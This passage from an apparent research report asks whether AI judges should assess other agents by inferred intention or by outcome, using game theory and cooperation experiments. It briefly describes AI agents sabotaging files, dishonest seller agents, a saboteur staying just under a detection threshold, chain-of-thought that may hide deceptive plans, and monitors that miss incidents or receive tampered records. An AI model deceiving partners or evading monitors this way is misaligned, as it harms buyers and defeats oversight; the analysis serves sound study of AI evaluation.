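# Should AI systems judge other agents by their inferred intentions or by their outcomes?

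## The question, and what intention and outcome mean for an AI agent

AI agents are programs, most of them built on large language models, that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages, running code and spending money. Many of them now deal with other AI agents, and some AI systems have the job of evaluating what other agents do. In this report, the judge is the system that evaluates, and the judged agent is the agent it evaluates. When something goes wrong, the judge can look at the outcome, which is what happened as a result of the agent's action, and at the intention, which is the result the agent was acting to bring about. The outcome can differ from what the agent intended. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over how much each should count when people judge people. An AI judge faces the same problem, though it can sometimes read the judged agent's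 reasoning or inspect its internal state.

### A corrupted file

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts. The agent asks a supplier's agent for a file of measurements, the supplier's agent sends one, and the manufacturer cuts a batch of metal to those measurements. Several of the measurements are wrong, so the batch is scrap and the manufacturer loses 40,000 dollars.

At least three explanations would leave the buyer with the same wrong numbers. The supplier's agent may have altered the measurements on purpose to sell more of the supplier's replacement parts. It may have garbled a few lines while converting the file to another format, then sent the result without checking. Or it may have converted and checked the file properly, but a network fault damaged it on the way. The network fault is an example of noise, meaning chance errors that make an agent's action, or its result,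 differ from what the agent intended.

The careless version is plausible. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on real documents from 52 professional fields. The models made edits and then reversed them, such as splitting an accounting ledger by expense category and merging it again, so a perfect model would return the original. After one such round trip, the three best models, all from early 2026, scored between 94 and 97 out of 100 for similarity to the original. After ten, they averaged about 75. The errors were sparse but severe, and the models did not flag them. Newer models may well do better. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, so the file type alone gives a judge some evidence of how likely an honest mistake was.

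Crossing intention with outcome gives four cases.

| | The buyer loses money | The buyer loses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent meant to cause the loss** | Intended harm: it alters the measurements and the buyer cuts the metal | Failed attempt: it alters the measurements, but the buyer's software rejects the file |
| **The agent did not mean to cause it** | Accident: a garbled conversion or a network fault | No harm: a sound file arrives |

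Psychologists use the same design to study moral judgement. *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* uses stories in which a woman called Grace stirs a white powder into her friend's coffee. Grace believes the powder is either sugar or poison, and the friend either dies or survives.

A judge that looks only at intention and one that looks only at outcome both condemn intended harm and accept acts that involve neither harmful intent nor harm. They disagree about failed attempts, which only the intention judge condemns, and accidents, which only the outcome judge condemns. People seem to consider both intention and outcome. In *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, participants rated how permissible such acts were, with higher numbers for more permissible. The average ratings were 5.86 for no harm, 3.48 for accidents, 2.32 for failed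 attempts and 1.29 for intended harm. Participants rated failed attempts below accidents, so intention weighed more, but they still rated accidents more than two points below equally innocent acts that hurt nobody.

The table does not show how much care an agent took. Conduct here means what the agent did given the evidence it had, including the precautions it took, apart from its motive and the result. The garbled conversion and the network fault share the accident cell, although only one of the two agents skipped a check. An agent that skips the check but happens to send an intact file falls in the no-harm cell, where neither the intention judge nor the outcome judge would fault it.

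### Who judges, and on what evidence

Several AI systems could end up judging the supplier's agent, and they would be doing different work.

The supplier, or the company that built its agent, may run a monitor, a system that watches the agent and raises an alert or stops it. According to the trade outlet IT Brief UK, OpenAI ran an AI monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding sessions in five months and got about 1,000 moderate alerts (fewer than one per ten thousand sessions), many of them from staff provoking the system on purpose, and none at the highest severity. But monitors do not cover everything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers put cheap monitors on most traffic and keep the strong ones for riskier work. It also reports that OpenAI's monitors missed an incident that its own models caused at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models,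 because they were not running on the tests involved.

The buyer's agent instead has to decide whether to order from this supplier again. Choosing partners often means guessing their motives from a limited record. *CoopEval* (2026) tested language-model agents in games that pit self-interest against cooperation. When agents could see a co-player's reputation, 58 per cent of their justifications expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies.

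Finally, the marketplace where the two agents met may sanction the supplier's agent by fining it, suspending it or lowering its rating. The buyer can impose some sanctions too, such as demanding a refund. But AI agents do not reliably sanction others. In the simulated markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), where sellers knew more than buyers about what the buyers needed, repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest sellers because the language-model buyers did not enforce honesty.

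One system can do more than one of these jobs, but each requires different skills. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists the ability to assess trustworthiness and the readiness to sanction others as separate properties to test. It also warns that when agents are bad at pursuing goals, their apparent cooperation or defection may not reflect any strategic intention.

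The judge nearly always has results to go on, such as the wrong measurements and the scrapped metal. It may have a record of actions, such as a log showing whether the supplier's agent ran a checking tool or edited the measurements one by one. It can ask the agent what happened and why. It may be able to read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, though this text may not match what drives the action. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) think this text is a sound source of evidence about deception for the models of their time, but doubt that it will stay one, since a more capable model might plan without writing the plan down. The judge may also have the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes,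 to use these numbers to separate honest from deceptive cases.

Judges differ in what evidence they can see. The buyer's agent would normally have the results and whatever the supplier's agent chooses to tell it. The supplier's own monitor might also have the logs and the chain of thought. Only someone who can run the model can inspect its activations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that someone may also feed a monitor tampered records. Experiments can test how accurately judges infer motives from this evidence.

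### What it means for an AI agent to intend something

There is no agreed definition of intention for an AI agent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multiagent systems, called the attempt to define it formally "the road to hell". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems genuinely have the intentionality people ascribe to them, but a judge can still use the word "intention" in a weaker sense. Smith and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition, under which a system has a belief or goal to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief or goal.

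That makes the matter partly testable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, a hidden-role game called Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They used some of a model's answers to infer a single number for its degree of belief, then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked those answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. Attributing beliefs to a model therefore helps predict its answers, at least for strong models and yes-or-no questions.

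To establish intention, a judge needs to know what an agent wanted as well as what it believed. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) sets out the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which an agent intends a result if it wants that result, believes that its act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A judge might establish that the supplier's agent knew the measurements were wrong and still not know what the agent wanted.

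*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a way to calculate whether an agent acted because its action would bring about a particular outcome. Put informally, the paper's definition is that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

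The formal version uses a structural causal influence model. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that stand for causal influence, in which some variables are matters of chance, one is the agent's decision, and some are utilities, numbers for how good the result is for the agent. A setting, $e$, fixes all the background facts that chance decides. A policy, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing. For a single variable $O$ (the definition also covers several at once), the agent intentionally causes the outcome of $O$ in setting $e$ when three conditions hold:

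1. There is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that includes $O$, and for each variable in it a set of settings, with $e$ among the settings for $O$. Call the collection of these sets $\mathbf{W}$.
2. There is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$, which the agent could have followed instead, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}} U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}} U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi}|\mathbf{W}}\Big]$$

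3. No smaller choice of $\mathbf{Y}$ or of the settings would satisfy that inequality.

The left side is the total utility the agent expects from what it did. The right side is the total utility it would expect from the alternative if, in the settings listed in $\mathbf{W}$, the variables in $\mathbf{Y}$ still took the values that $\pi$ would have given them. Both expectations depend on the agent's own beliefs about the world, which may be mistaken.

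The first case is the saboteur, with invented numbers. Altering the file takes the agent 1 unit of effort. The buyer's loss is worth 10 to the agent because it leads to a replacement order, and the buyer's software catches an altered file one time in ten. Sabotage is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, while sending a sound file is worth 0. If the buyer's loss were guaranteed in the nine cases out of ten where sabotage would have worked, sending a sound file would be worth 9, since the replacement order would arrive without the effort. The inequality then holds, because 8 is less than 9. Without the guaranteed loss it would fail, because 8 is more than 0, so the loss belongs in $\mathbf{Y}$ and the agent intended it.

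The careless agent gets a reward of 5 for delivering the file, loses 1 of that reward if it checks, and gains nothing from the buyer's loss. Sending the file unchecked is therefore worth 5, and checking first is worth 4. Guaranteeing the buyer's loss would not make checking more attractive, so the inequality fails and the loss was not intended. The agent intended to save the effort of checking. Putting both the saved effort and the loss into $\mathbf{Y}$ would satisfy the inequality, but the saved effort is enough by itself, so condition 3 excludes the loss.

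Ward and colleagues prove that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that would have been the same under every policy. The network fault damages the file whatever the agent does, so even a saboteur did not intentionally cause that loss. If an attempt at sabotage fails, there is no loss to have caused. Yet the saboteur's reason for acting is the same in all these cases. To learn which row of the table it is in, a judge should therefore ask whether the buyer's loss was part of the agent's reason in any setting, whether or not that includes today's.

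A harder case is the agent that notices the garbled lines and sends the file anyway to meet a deadline. Under this definition the loss is still unintended, as with Alice's car. The definition captures what lawyers call direct intent but leaves out indirect intent, which also covers almost certain side-effects. Many people would judge this agent more harshly. In *Crime and punishment*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2008) notes that philosophers standardly count an outcome as intentional when the agent both desired and foresaw it, but he varied desire and belief separately in his experiments because the proper definition was in dispute.

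A judge rarely knows another agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. Let $\Gamma(M)$ be the policy an agent adopts in situation $M$. The agent behaviourally intends the outcome if its policy changes once the outcome is fixed in advance, so that $\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi}|\mathbf{W}})$. As before, $\mathbf{Y}$ and $\mathbf{W}$ must contain nothing superfluous. In the case of the file, the judge would rerun the order and tell the supplier's agent that the buyer has already ruined the batch and needs replacements. If the agent now leaves the measurements alone, it was altering them to bring about that outcome. The two versions are provably equivalent for an agent that picks the best policy under every such change and switches policies only for a strict gain. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

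The test worked well on GPT-4, a model from 2023, in a game where it had to get a user to say "banana". It dropped hints, stopped once the user had said the word, and carried on when the user said "apple" instead. The test worked less well when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the extra sentence may have told the model what the text was about, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. A judge that reruns the file order faces the same risk, because a sentence meant to fix one outcome can also change what the agent believes or wants.

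### Four answers

There are four main positions on how a judge should treat the supplier's agent:

- The judge should go by intention, so that a saboteur answers for the altered file even if the buyer's software catches it, and an agent that meant no harm does not answer for the loss.
- The judge should go by outcome, so that 40,000 dollars of scrap counts the same whichever story is true.
- The judge should measure conduct against a standard of care, asking what a reasonable agent would have checked before sending the file.
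- The purpose of the judgement should decide, so that intention and outcome carry different weights in monitoring, choosing partners and sanctioning, much as Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, find that people lean more on an agent's mental state when they judge how wrong an act was than when they set a punishment.

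## The case for judging by intentions

### Answering only for what one controls

Suppose two suppliers' agents each alter a file of measurements on purpose. One buyer's software rejects the file it receives, but the other buyer's software accepts its file, and that buyer cuts the metal and loses $40,000. Neither agent could influence which buyer had the better software, so it seems arbitrary to think worse of the one whose file was accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the idea behind this reaction the Control Principle, which holds that people can be morally assessed for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. It follows that two people should not be assessed differently if they differ only in things that neither of them controlled.

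Immanuel Kant held that a good will keeps its full worth even when bad luck stops it from achieving anything, and Adam Smith wrote that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to "the intention or affection of the heart". Many ordinary reactions fit this view. For example, people usually stop blaming a woman for treading on their toes when they learn that someone pushed her.

Other reactions conflict with judging by intentions alone. Most people blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose victim happened to trip just as the bullet arrived. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this conflict famous in a pair of articles in the 1970s. Williams introduced the term moral luck, which here means that people judge two agents with the same intention differently because chance gave them different outcomes. The law is divided too. American law generally punishes attempted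 murder less than murder, but the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, prescribes the same punishment for attempts and completed crimes for at least some offences. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why a criminal who fails by accident should get a lighter sentence when he "may be equally dangerous and equally wicked".

A defender of the Control Principle can explain part of the ordinary reaction without accepting that luck affects blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Michael Zimmerman the view that a successful murderer is responsible for more than an unsuccessful one, since he is responsible for a death, but need not be more blameworthy. On this view, a marketplace could charge one saboteur's supplier 40,000 dollars and the other's nothing, while suspending both agents for the same length of time. Compensation can therefore still depend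 on the loss when agents are judged by their intentions.

The harder problem is that luck also affects intentions. Nagel distinguished luck in outcomes from luck in a person's circumstances, in their character and in the causes of their choices. A person who collaborated with the Nazis in 1930s Germany might have led an exemplary life if his employer had moved him to Argentina in 1929. Nagel wrote that once we subtract everything a person did not control, the area left for moral judgement seems to shrink "to an extensionless point".

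A strict reading of the Control Principle would clear the saboteur along with everyone else, because an AI agent's developer chose its training and its operator wrote its instructions. One could apply the principle only to the results of actions, but that limit would need a separate justification. The principle also fails to separate bad motives from carelessness. If two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and only one encounters a child in the road, the principle requires the same judgement of both but leaves open how harsh it should be. The principle is therefore a better argument against judging by outcomes than for judging by intentions alone.

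The words "equally dangerous" in Hart's phrase support a different argument, one based on predicting behavior rather than assigning blame. A buyer deciding whether to order again may not care whether the supplier's agent deserves blame.

### What an intention predicts

Suppose two suppliers' agents have each caused a buyer to lose one batch of metal. One is a saboteur that alters every file it sends, and the buyer's software misses nine in ten of the altered files. The other sends sound files, but a network fault damages two in every hundred. Their records of losses are identical so far, but over the next hundred orders the saboteur would ruin about 90 batches and the network fault about two. These numbers are invented, but any similar numbers would also give very different forecasts. A saboteur whose only attempt failed has the same forecast of 90, even though it has caused no losses.

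Knowing an agent's intention also helps to predict what it will do when conditions change. The rate of past accidents is informative only while the conditions that produced it last. If the buyer installs better software, a saboteur that meant to cause the buyer's loss may look for a way around it, which a network fault will not do.

This argument works only if the intention persists. An AI agent's intention can disappear quickly if the developer retrains the agent or the operator rewrites its instructions, so an old bad intention may be weaker evidence about an AI agent than about a person of settled character. Carelessness can also persist, and an agent that garbles files when converting them will probably garble more. Intentions should therefore predict future behavior better than true accidents do, but not always better than a record of sloppy work.

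### Kindness depends on the alternatives

People often treat others according to what they think those others meant to do. Economists call this intention-based reciprocity: returning kindness for meant kindness and harm for meant harm, rather than matching payoffs alone. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, gave it a mathematical form for games between two players who know each other's options and payoffs. His measure of how kind player 2 is to player 1 is

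$$f_2 = \frac{\pi_1 - \pi_1^{e}}{\pi_1^{h} - \pi_1^{\min}}$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the payoff player 2's choice gives player 1 if player 1 does what player 2 expects. The most player 2 could have given is $\pi_1^{h}$, and the least is $\pi_1^{\min}$. The equitable payoff, $\pi_1^{e}$, is halfway between the most and the least player 2 could have given, leaving out wasteful options that make one player worse off and the other no better off. If player 2 could not affect player 1's payoff, kindness is zero.

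Each player then cares about money and about answering kindness in kind. Player 1 chooses an action to maximise

$$U_1 = \pi_1 + \tilde{f}_2\,(1 + f_1)$$

where $\tilde{f}_2$ is how kind player 1 believes player 2 is being, and $f_1$ is player 1's own kindness. When $\tilde{f}_2$ is positive, player 1 gains from being kind. When it is negative, player 1 gains from being unkind.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets 0.8 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.2 and the partner gets nothing. Suppose also that player 2 expects player 1 to cooperate, and cooperates too. Player 2 could have given player 1 either 0.8 or 0, so the equitable payoff is 0.4 and player 2's kindness is (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.5. By the same formula,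 player 1's kindness is 0.5 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.55 to player 1, and defecting is worth 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.45. Player 1 cooperates, though defecting pays more money. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, defecting would be worth 12.25 and cooperating only 8.75, because the value of kindness in the model does not grow with the stakes.

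If player 2 can no longer defect, player 1 still gets the same benefit from player 2's cooperation. But the most and the least that player 2 could have given are now equal, so player 2's kindness is zero. Player 1 compares 0.8 from cooperating with 1.2 from defecting, and defects. Rabin explains that people are not grateful to somebody who is only doing what he must.

Player 2's beliefs matter as much as her options. In another of his examples, two people would rather spend an evening together than apart, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers boxing. Player 2 goes to the boxing. If she expected player 1 to be there, her kindness is 0, because she was going to meet him. If she expected him to be at the opera, her kindness is −1, because she accepted a worse evening for herself in order to spoil his.

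Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether people's responses to an offer depend on what else the proposer could have offered. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and a responder either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In one version, the proposer could keep 80 per cent or offer an equal split. In another, the proposer could keep 80 per cent or only 20 per cent. Someone who cared only about the division of money would respond to the 80 per cent proposal the same way in both versions. Responders rejected it significantly less often when the proposer's only alternative was to keep 20 per cent. Keeping 80 per cent looks less greedy when the only other choice is to give most of the money away than when an equal split is available.

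*A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) describes a game in which second movers strongly rewarded helpful first moves and punished harmful ones when people had chosen those moves. Both responses were significantly weaker when a random process chose the same moves.

These experiments are about human feelings, which an AI judge need not have. But it can still compare what an agent did with what else the agent could have done, and use that as evidence of intent. Suppose the supplier's agent sends measurements rounded to the nearest millimetre, and the buyer has to spend $5,000 on rework. If the agent also had an exact copy and knew that the buyer needed it, sending the rounded one looks unkind. If it had only the rounded copy, sending it is little evidence of ill will. The rework bill is the same in both cases, but a log of the files available to the agent would help the judge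 tell them apart.

In Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, however, mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone. If each player expects the other to defect, each sees the other's defection as unkind and prefers to defect in return. Two agents that wrongly suspect each other of hostility could therefore keep confirming the suspicion.

### What happens when intentions are visible

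In Rabin's model, players always carry out the action they choose. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013), in *It's the thought that counts*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. In each round, a player could cooperate, which cost 2 points and gave the partner 3 or 8 points, depending on the session, or defect, which cost nothing and gave nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, for an average of eight rounds.

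Some participants saw both their partner's choice and the action the computer carried out. Others saw only the action, and a third group played without errors. The choices had neutral labels, A and B. In total, 338 people took part at Harvard.

In theory, seeing intentions should matter most when the benefit is low. With errors included, two players who always intend to cooperate earn an average of 0.875 points each per round, and two who always intend to defect earn 0.125. A player who intends to defect against one who intends to cooperate earns 2.375 on average.

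Suppose intentions are visible, and both players cooperate until either one intends to defect, after which both defect for good. A player who breaks this arrangement gains 2.375 − 0.875 = 1.5 points at once, but gets 0.125 instead of 0.875 in every later round, a loss of 0.75 each time. With a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, the game has seven more rounds on average, so the expected loss is 7 × 0.75 = 5.25 points. This is more than the 1.5 points gained, so both players do better by continuing to cooperate.

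If players see only actions, the corresponding strategy, called Grim, is to cooperate until either player's action is a defection. Now an accident also ends cooperation. Both cooperative choices go through unchanged with probability 49/64, so nearly a quarter of rounds would trigger permanent defection between two players who mean well. Once that happens, each can expect 1 more point in total, counting from the next round if there is one. The value of following Grim, $V$, therefore satisfies

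$$V = 0.875 + \tfrac{7}{8}\left[\tfrac{49}{64}V + \tfrac{15}{64}\times 1\right], \qquad V \approx 3.27$$

A player who instead defects once, and then goes back to following Grim, expects

$$2.375 + \tfrac{7}{8}\left[\tfrac{7}{64}V + \tfrac{57}{64}\times 1\right] \approx 3.47$$

The defector now gains by defecting. It has less future cooperation to lose, because an accident would probably have ended the cooperation soon anyway, and there is a small chance that an error will turn the defection into cooperation. More forgiving strategies do not solve the problem, because permanent defection is the only equilibrium when the benefit is low and intentions are hidden. When the benefit is high, cooperation can be an equilibrium whether or not intentions are visible.

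The participants behaved much as the theory predicts. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last four games of each session, after people had time to learn.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Errors, intentions visible | No errors | Errors, only actions visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| 4 | 75% | 78% | 59% |

Showing people each other's intentions roughly offset the damage errors did to cooperation. Three of the four control groups came from an earlier study by the same researchers, so the comparison is not fully randomized, but the differences between groups are large.

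When a partner's choice and the action carried out differed, participants followed the choice in 82 per cent of cases. Rand and colleagues also estimated that strategies that ignored outcomes altogether accounted for 77 per cent of play with the low benefit and 69 per cent with the high benefit. Strategies were also simpler when intentions were visible. About three-quarters or more of the cooperative strategies then depended on nothing earlier than the previous round, compared with 43 per cent when participants saw only actions. Participants who considered earlier rounds were probably trying to work out from a series of actions what their partner had meant.

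Some participants did use outcomes, in opposite ways. When the benefit was low, about 15 per cent were punitive. They counted a round as cooperative only if the partner had both meant to cooperate and done so, and they retaliated after two uncooperative rounds in a row. When the benefit was high, about 19 per cent were tolerant. They retaliated only if the partner had both meant to defect and done so, so a partner who tried to defect but failed would have gone unpunished. The researchers suggest that punitive players may have disliked falling behind, or feared that a partner who had defected by accident would expect retaliation and defect again. Tolerant players may have wanted to show that they were still willing to cooperate when there was a lot to gain.

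These minorities weaken the case for completely ignoring outcomes. With the low benefit, the punitive strategy would have earned an estimated 5.2 points, against 5.5 for the best intention-only strategies, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the high benefit, the tolerant strategy did about as well as its intention-only counterpart. People also did not learn to ignore outcomes over time, as the share of play that combined outcomes with intentions rose between the first four games and the last four. In one-shot games, people punish accidents more readily. Refusing to cooperate at all lowered people's scores the most. With the high benefit and visible intentions, always defecting earned about 19 points, roughly half as much as the conditional strategies.

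The design also gave participants no way to reduce the chance of an error by taking more care. Ignoring accidents therefore could not make them careless, but it might make the supplier's agent less careful if that agent can choose whether to check its files.

### When the judge has to infer the intention

These results may not apply to AI judges, because the computer showed participants exactly what their partners had chosen. A real judge has to infer this from incomplete evidence, and an agent that announces its own intentions may lie. When participants could see only their partners' actions, much of the cooperation disappeared.

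Rand and colleagues did not test partly reliable readings of intention, but their payoffs are enough to work out how accurate such readings would need to be in a simple case. Suppose that both players see the same reading of each choice, that each reading is wrong with probability $q$, and that both follow Grim using the readings instead of the actions. Let $L$ be what a player loses per round when cooperation ends, which is 0.75 with the low benefit and 4.5 with the high one. The immediate gain from defecting is 1.5 in both cases. Cooperation then holds if

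$$\tfrac{7}{8}\,L\,(1-q)(1-2q) \;\ge\; 1.5\left[1 - \tfrac{7}{8}(1-q)^2\right]$$

Players can still cooperate if the readings are wrong up to about 11 per cent of the time when the benefit is low, or almost a third of the time when it is high. The actions misrepresent the choice 12.5 per cent of the time, so in the low-benefit game the readings need to be only slightly more accurate than the actions to make cooperation possible. Players who combined the readings with the actions might manage with less accurate readings. But if each player had a private reading, the players could disagree about whether anyone had defected, which would make cooperation harder to sustain.

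So the case for judging by intentions still holds despite the objection, but only if the AI system infers intentions accurately enough. How accurate it must be depends on how much the parties gain from working together.

### A program that infers motives

In 2025, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, described a program that does the inference itself. Their Bayesian Reciprocator watches what other players do and estimates what they value. It then helps those that seem to share its own values, which include helping others like itself. If $R_i$ is the program's own payoff and $R_j$ is another player's, the program $i$ maximises

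$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} R_j \, B_{ij}(U = U_i)$$

The term $B_{ij}(U = U_i)$ is the program's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that player $j$ shares its utility function. The program gives the other player's payoff as much weight as its own when this value is 1, and no weight when it is 0.

It starts with a belief of 0.5 that another player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator, and divides the rest among the other types it knows about. After each action $a_j$ in a game $G$, it updates by Bayes' rule:

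$$B_{ij}^{t}(U \mid a_j, G) \;\propto\; P(a_j \mid U, G, B_{ji}) \; B_{ij}^{t-1}(U)$$

A type becomes more credible if an agent of that type would probably have taken the action the program observed. The probability $P$ allows for errors, so an unhelpful action may indicate selfishness or be a mistake.

An example with invented error rates shows how the program weighs the two. Alice can pay 1 point to give Bob 3 points, or keep her point. Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator. He believes with probability 0.5 that Alice is one too, with 0.25 that she is selfish, and with 0.25 that she is altruistic, meaning that she values everyone's payoff equally. A reciprocator or an altruist would give and a selfish player would keep the point, but each does the opposite by mistake one time in ten. If Alice keeps her point in the first round, Bob's belief that she is selfish rises to 0.75, and his belief that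 she is a reciprocator falls to 0.17. Bob would now refuse to pay 1 point to give her 3, because he weights her gain by his belief that she is a reciprocator, which makes it worth only about 0.17 × 3 = 0.5 points to him.

If Alice had given twice before keeping her point, and Bob had not had a turn in between, he would still assign a probability of 0.64 to her being a reciprocator after the refusal. He would keep helping her. He would interpret the same action differently because her earlier gifts make a slip the more likely explanation. A fixed rule such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, would retaliate in both cases.

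The inference becomes harder once both players have acted. If Alice refuses to help Bob after Bob has refused to help her, she may be selfish, or she may be a reciprocator who has concluded that Bob is selfish. To tell which, Bob needs to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that players know which events they have both seen. Bob can then estimate Alice's beliefs by working out what an outsider who had seen only those events would believe. This keeps the calculation manageable when every action is visible either to just two players or to everybody. When different groups see different events, the number of sets of beliefs to track can double with each additional player in the worst case.

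The researchers tested the program in simulated evolution, where players that earned more were more likely to be copied. In one set of tests, it competed against selfish and altruistic players, with different payoffs and options in every game. The Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when pairs played at least three games together. With nine games per pair, it remained more common than the selfish players as long as fewer than 30 per cent of actions went wrong. It also did well when players never met twice but could watch each other's interactions with third parties.

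In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator, which infers other players' motives, faced established strategies, including tit-for-tat, more forgiving versions of it and strategies designed to extort cooperation. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, cooperation broke down once errors affected more than about 10 per cent of actions. With it, the Bayesian Reciprocator remained the most successful strategy at error rates two to three times higher. This is good evidence that inferring motives can be worthwhile when actions are noisy, although the opponents were simple programs and not language models.

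Misperceiving actions damaged cooperation far more than making mistakes in carrying them out. When players relied on watching each other, cooperation survived even when more than 20 per cent of actions went wrong, but selfish players took over once observers misperceived about 7.5 per cent of actions. After a misperception, each observer still assumes that everyone else saw the same thing, so their beliefs diverge. AI judges working from incomplete or tampered logs could have the same problem.

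The program also needs a list of possible types in advance. Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero, so the program can never infer a type missing from the list. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a player cannot fake the program's cooperative behaviour without actually adopting it, and that a false cooperator would give itself away after defecting a few times. That would be too late if the first defection did the serious harm, as it would with an agent that sends good files until a very large order arrives.

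Finally, the program uses the true rate at which actions go wrong. If Bob assumes an error rate of 2.5 per cent, he will be 93 per cent sure after Alice's first refusal that she is selfish. He should be only 44 per cent sure if the true rate is 30 per cent. For the supplier's agent, the error rate is how often an honest agent sends a bad file. The tests by Laban and colleagues suggest that this varies widely with the model, the type of file and the number of edits.

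## The case for judging by outcomes

The buyer's agent can see that it has lost $40,000 without knowing how often honest suppliers make mistakes or what types of supplier exist. People who favour judging by outcomes start from this advantage, that a judge can usually observe a loss even when it can see nothing else. It can also compare losses between agents of different design. A ruined batch costs the buyer the same whether the supplier uses a language model that writes out its reasoning or a simple script with no reasoning to read. Outcomes are also harder to fake than motives, because a harmless-looking chain of thought does not make scrap metal usable. Finally, the loss is what harms the buyer, whatever caused it.

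Agents can still hide some outcomes, for example by copying a customer list without leaving a trace. The argument is strongest for harms that the victim is bound to notice.

### Cooperating while the results are good enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, designed a game-playing agent that decides whether to cooperate by looking only at its own rewards. They wanted it to work when an agent cannot see what its partner does, or cannot tell what the partner's actions will lead to. It follows three steps:

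1. The agent computes two averages in advance. One is the reward per round it would earn if both players cooperated, $\rho_{CC}$. The other is what it would earn if it cooperated and its partner defected, $\rho_{CD}$.
2. It sets a threshold between them, $T = (1-\alpha)\rho_{CC} + \alpha\rho_{CD}$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how lenient the agent is.
3. It keeps a running average of its rewards. It cooperates while that average is above $T$ and defects otherwise.

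Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer gains 11 points from an order when the file is sound and loses 20 when a bad file ruins the batch. An honest supplier's files ruin one batch in 31, so its orders are worth 10 points on average. A dishonest supplier's files ruin nine in 31, for an average of 2. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, the threshold is 8.

If the first ruined batch comes after 20 sound orders, the buyer's average is still about 9.5, and the buyer keeps cooperating. If it comes on the third order, the average drops to 0.7 and the buyer stops cooperating, perhaps by paying late. Eight sound orders in a row would then bring the average back above 8, assuming that paying late earns the buyer nothing extra. The supplier could speed this up by giving the buyer more than it owes, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

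They prove two long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both players end up with the rewards of full cooperation. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the partner earns no more than it would if both always defected. The proof assumes that average rewards eventually settle at the same level wherever the game starts. A single bad file that closed the buyer's factory for good would violate that assumption.

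The second guarantee also leaves a gap. In the example, a supplier that ruined slightly fewer than three batches in 31 would keep the buyer's average above 8, so it could add almost two acts of sabotage to every honest accident without losing the buyer's cooperation. A stricter threshold would narrow the gap, but honest suppliers would more often fall below it after a run of bad luck.

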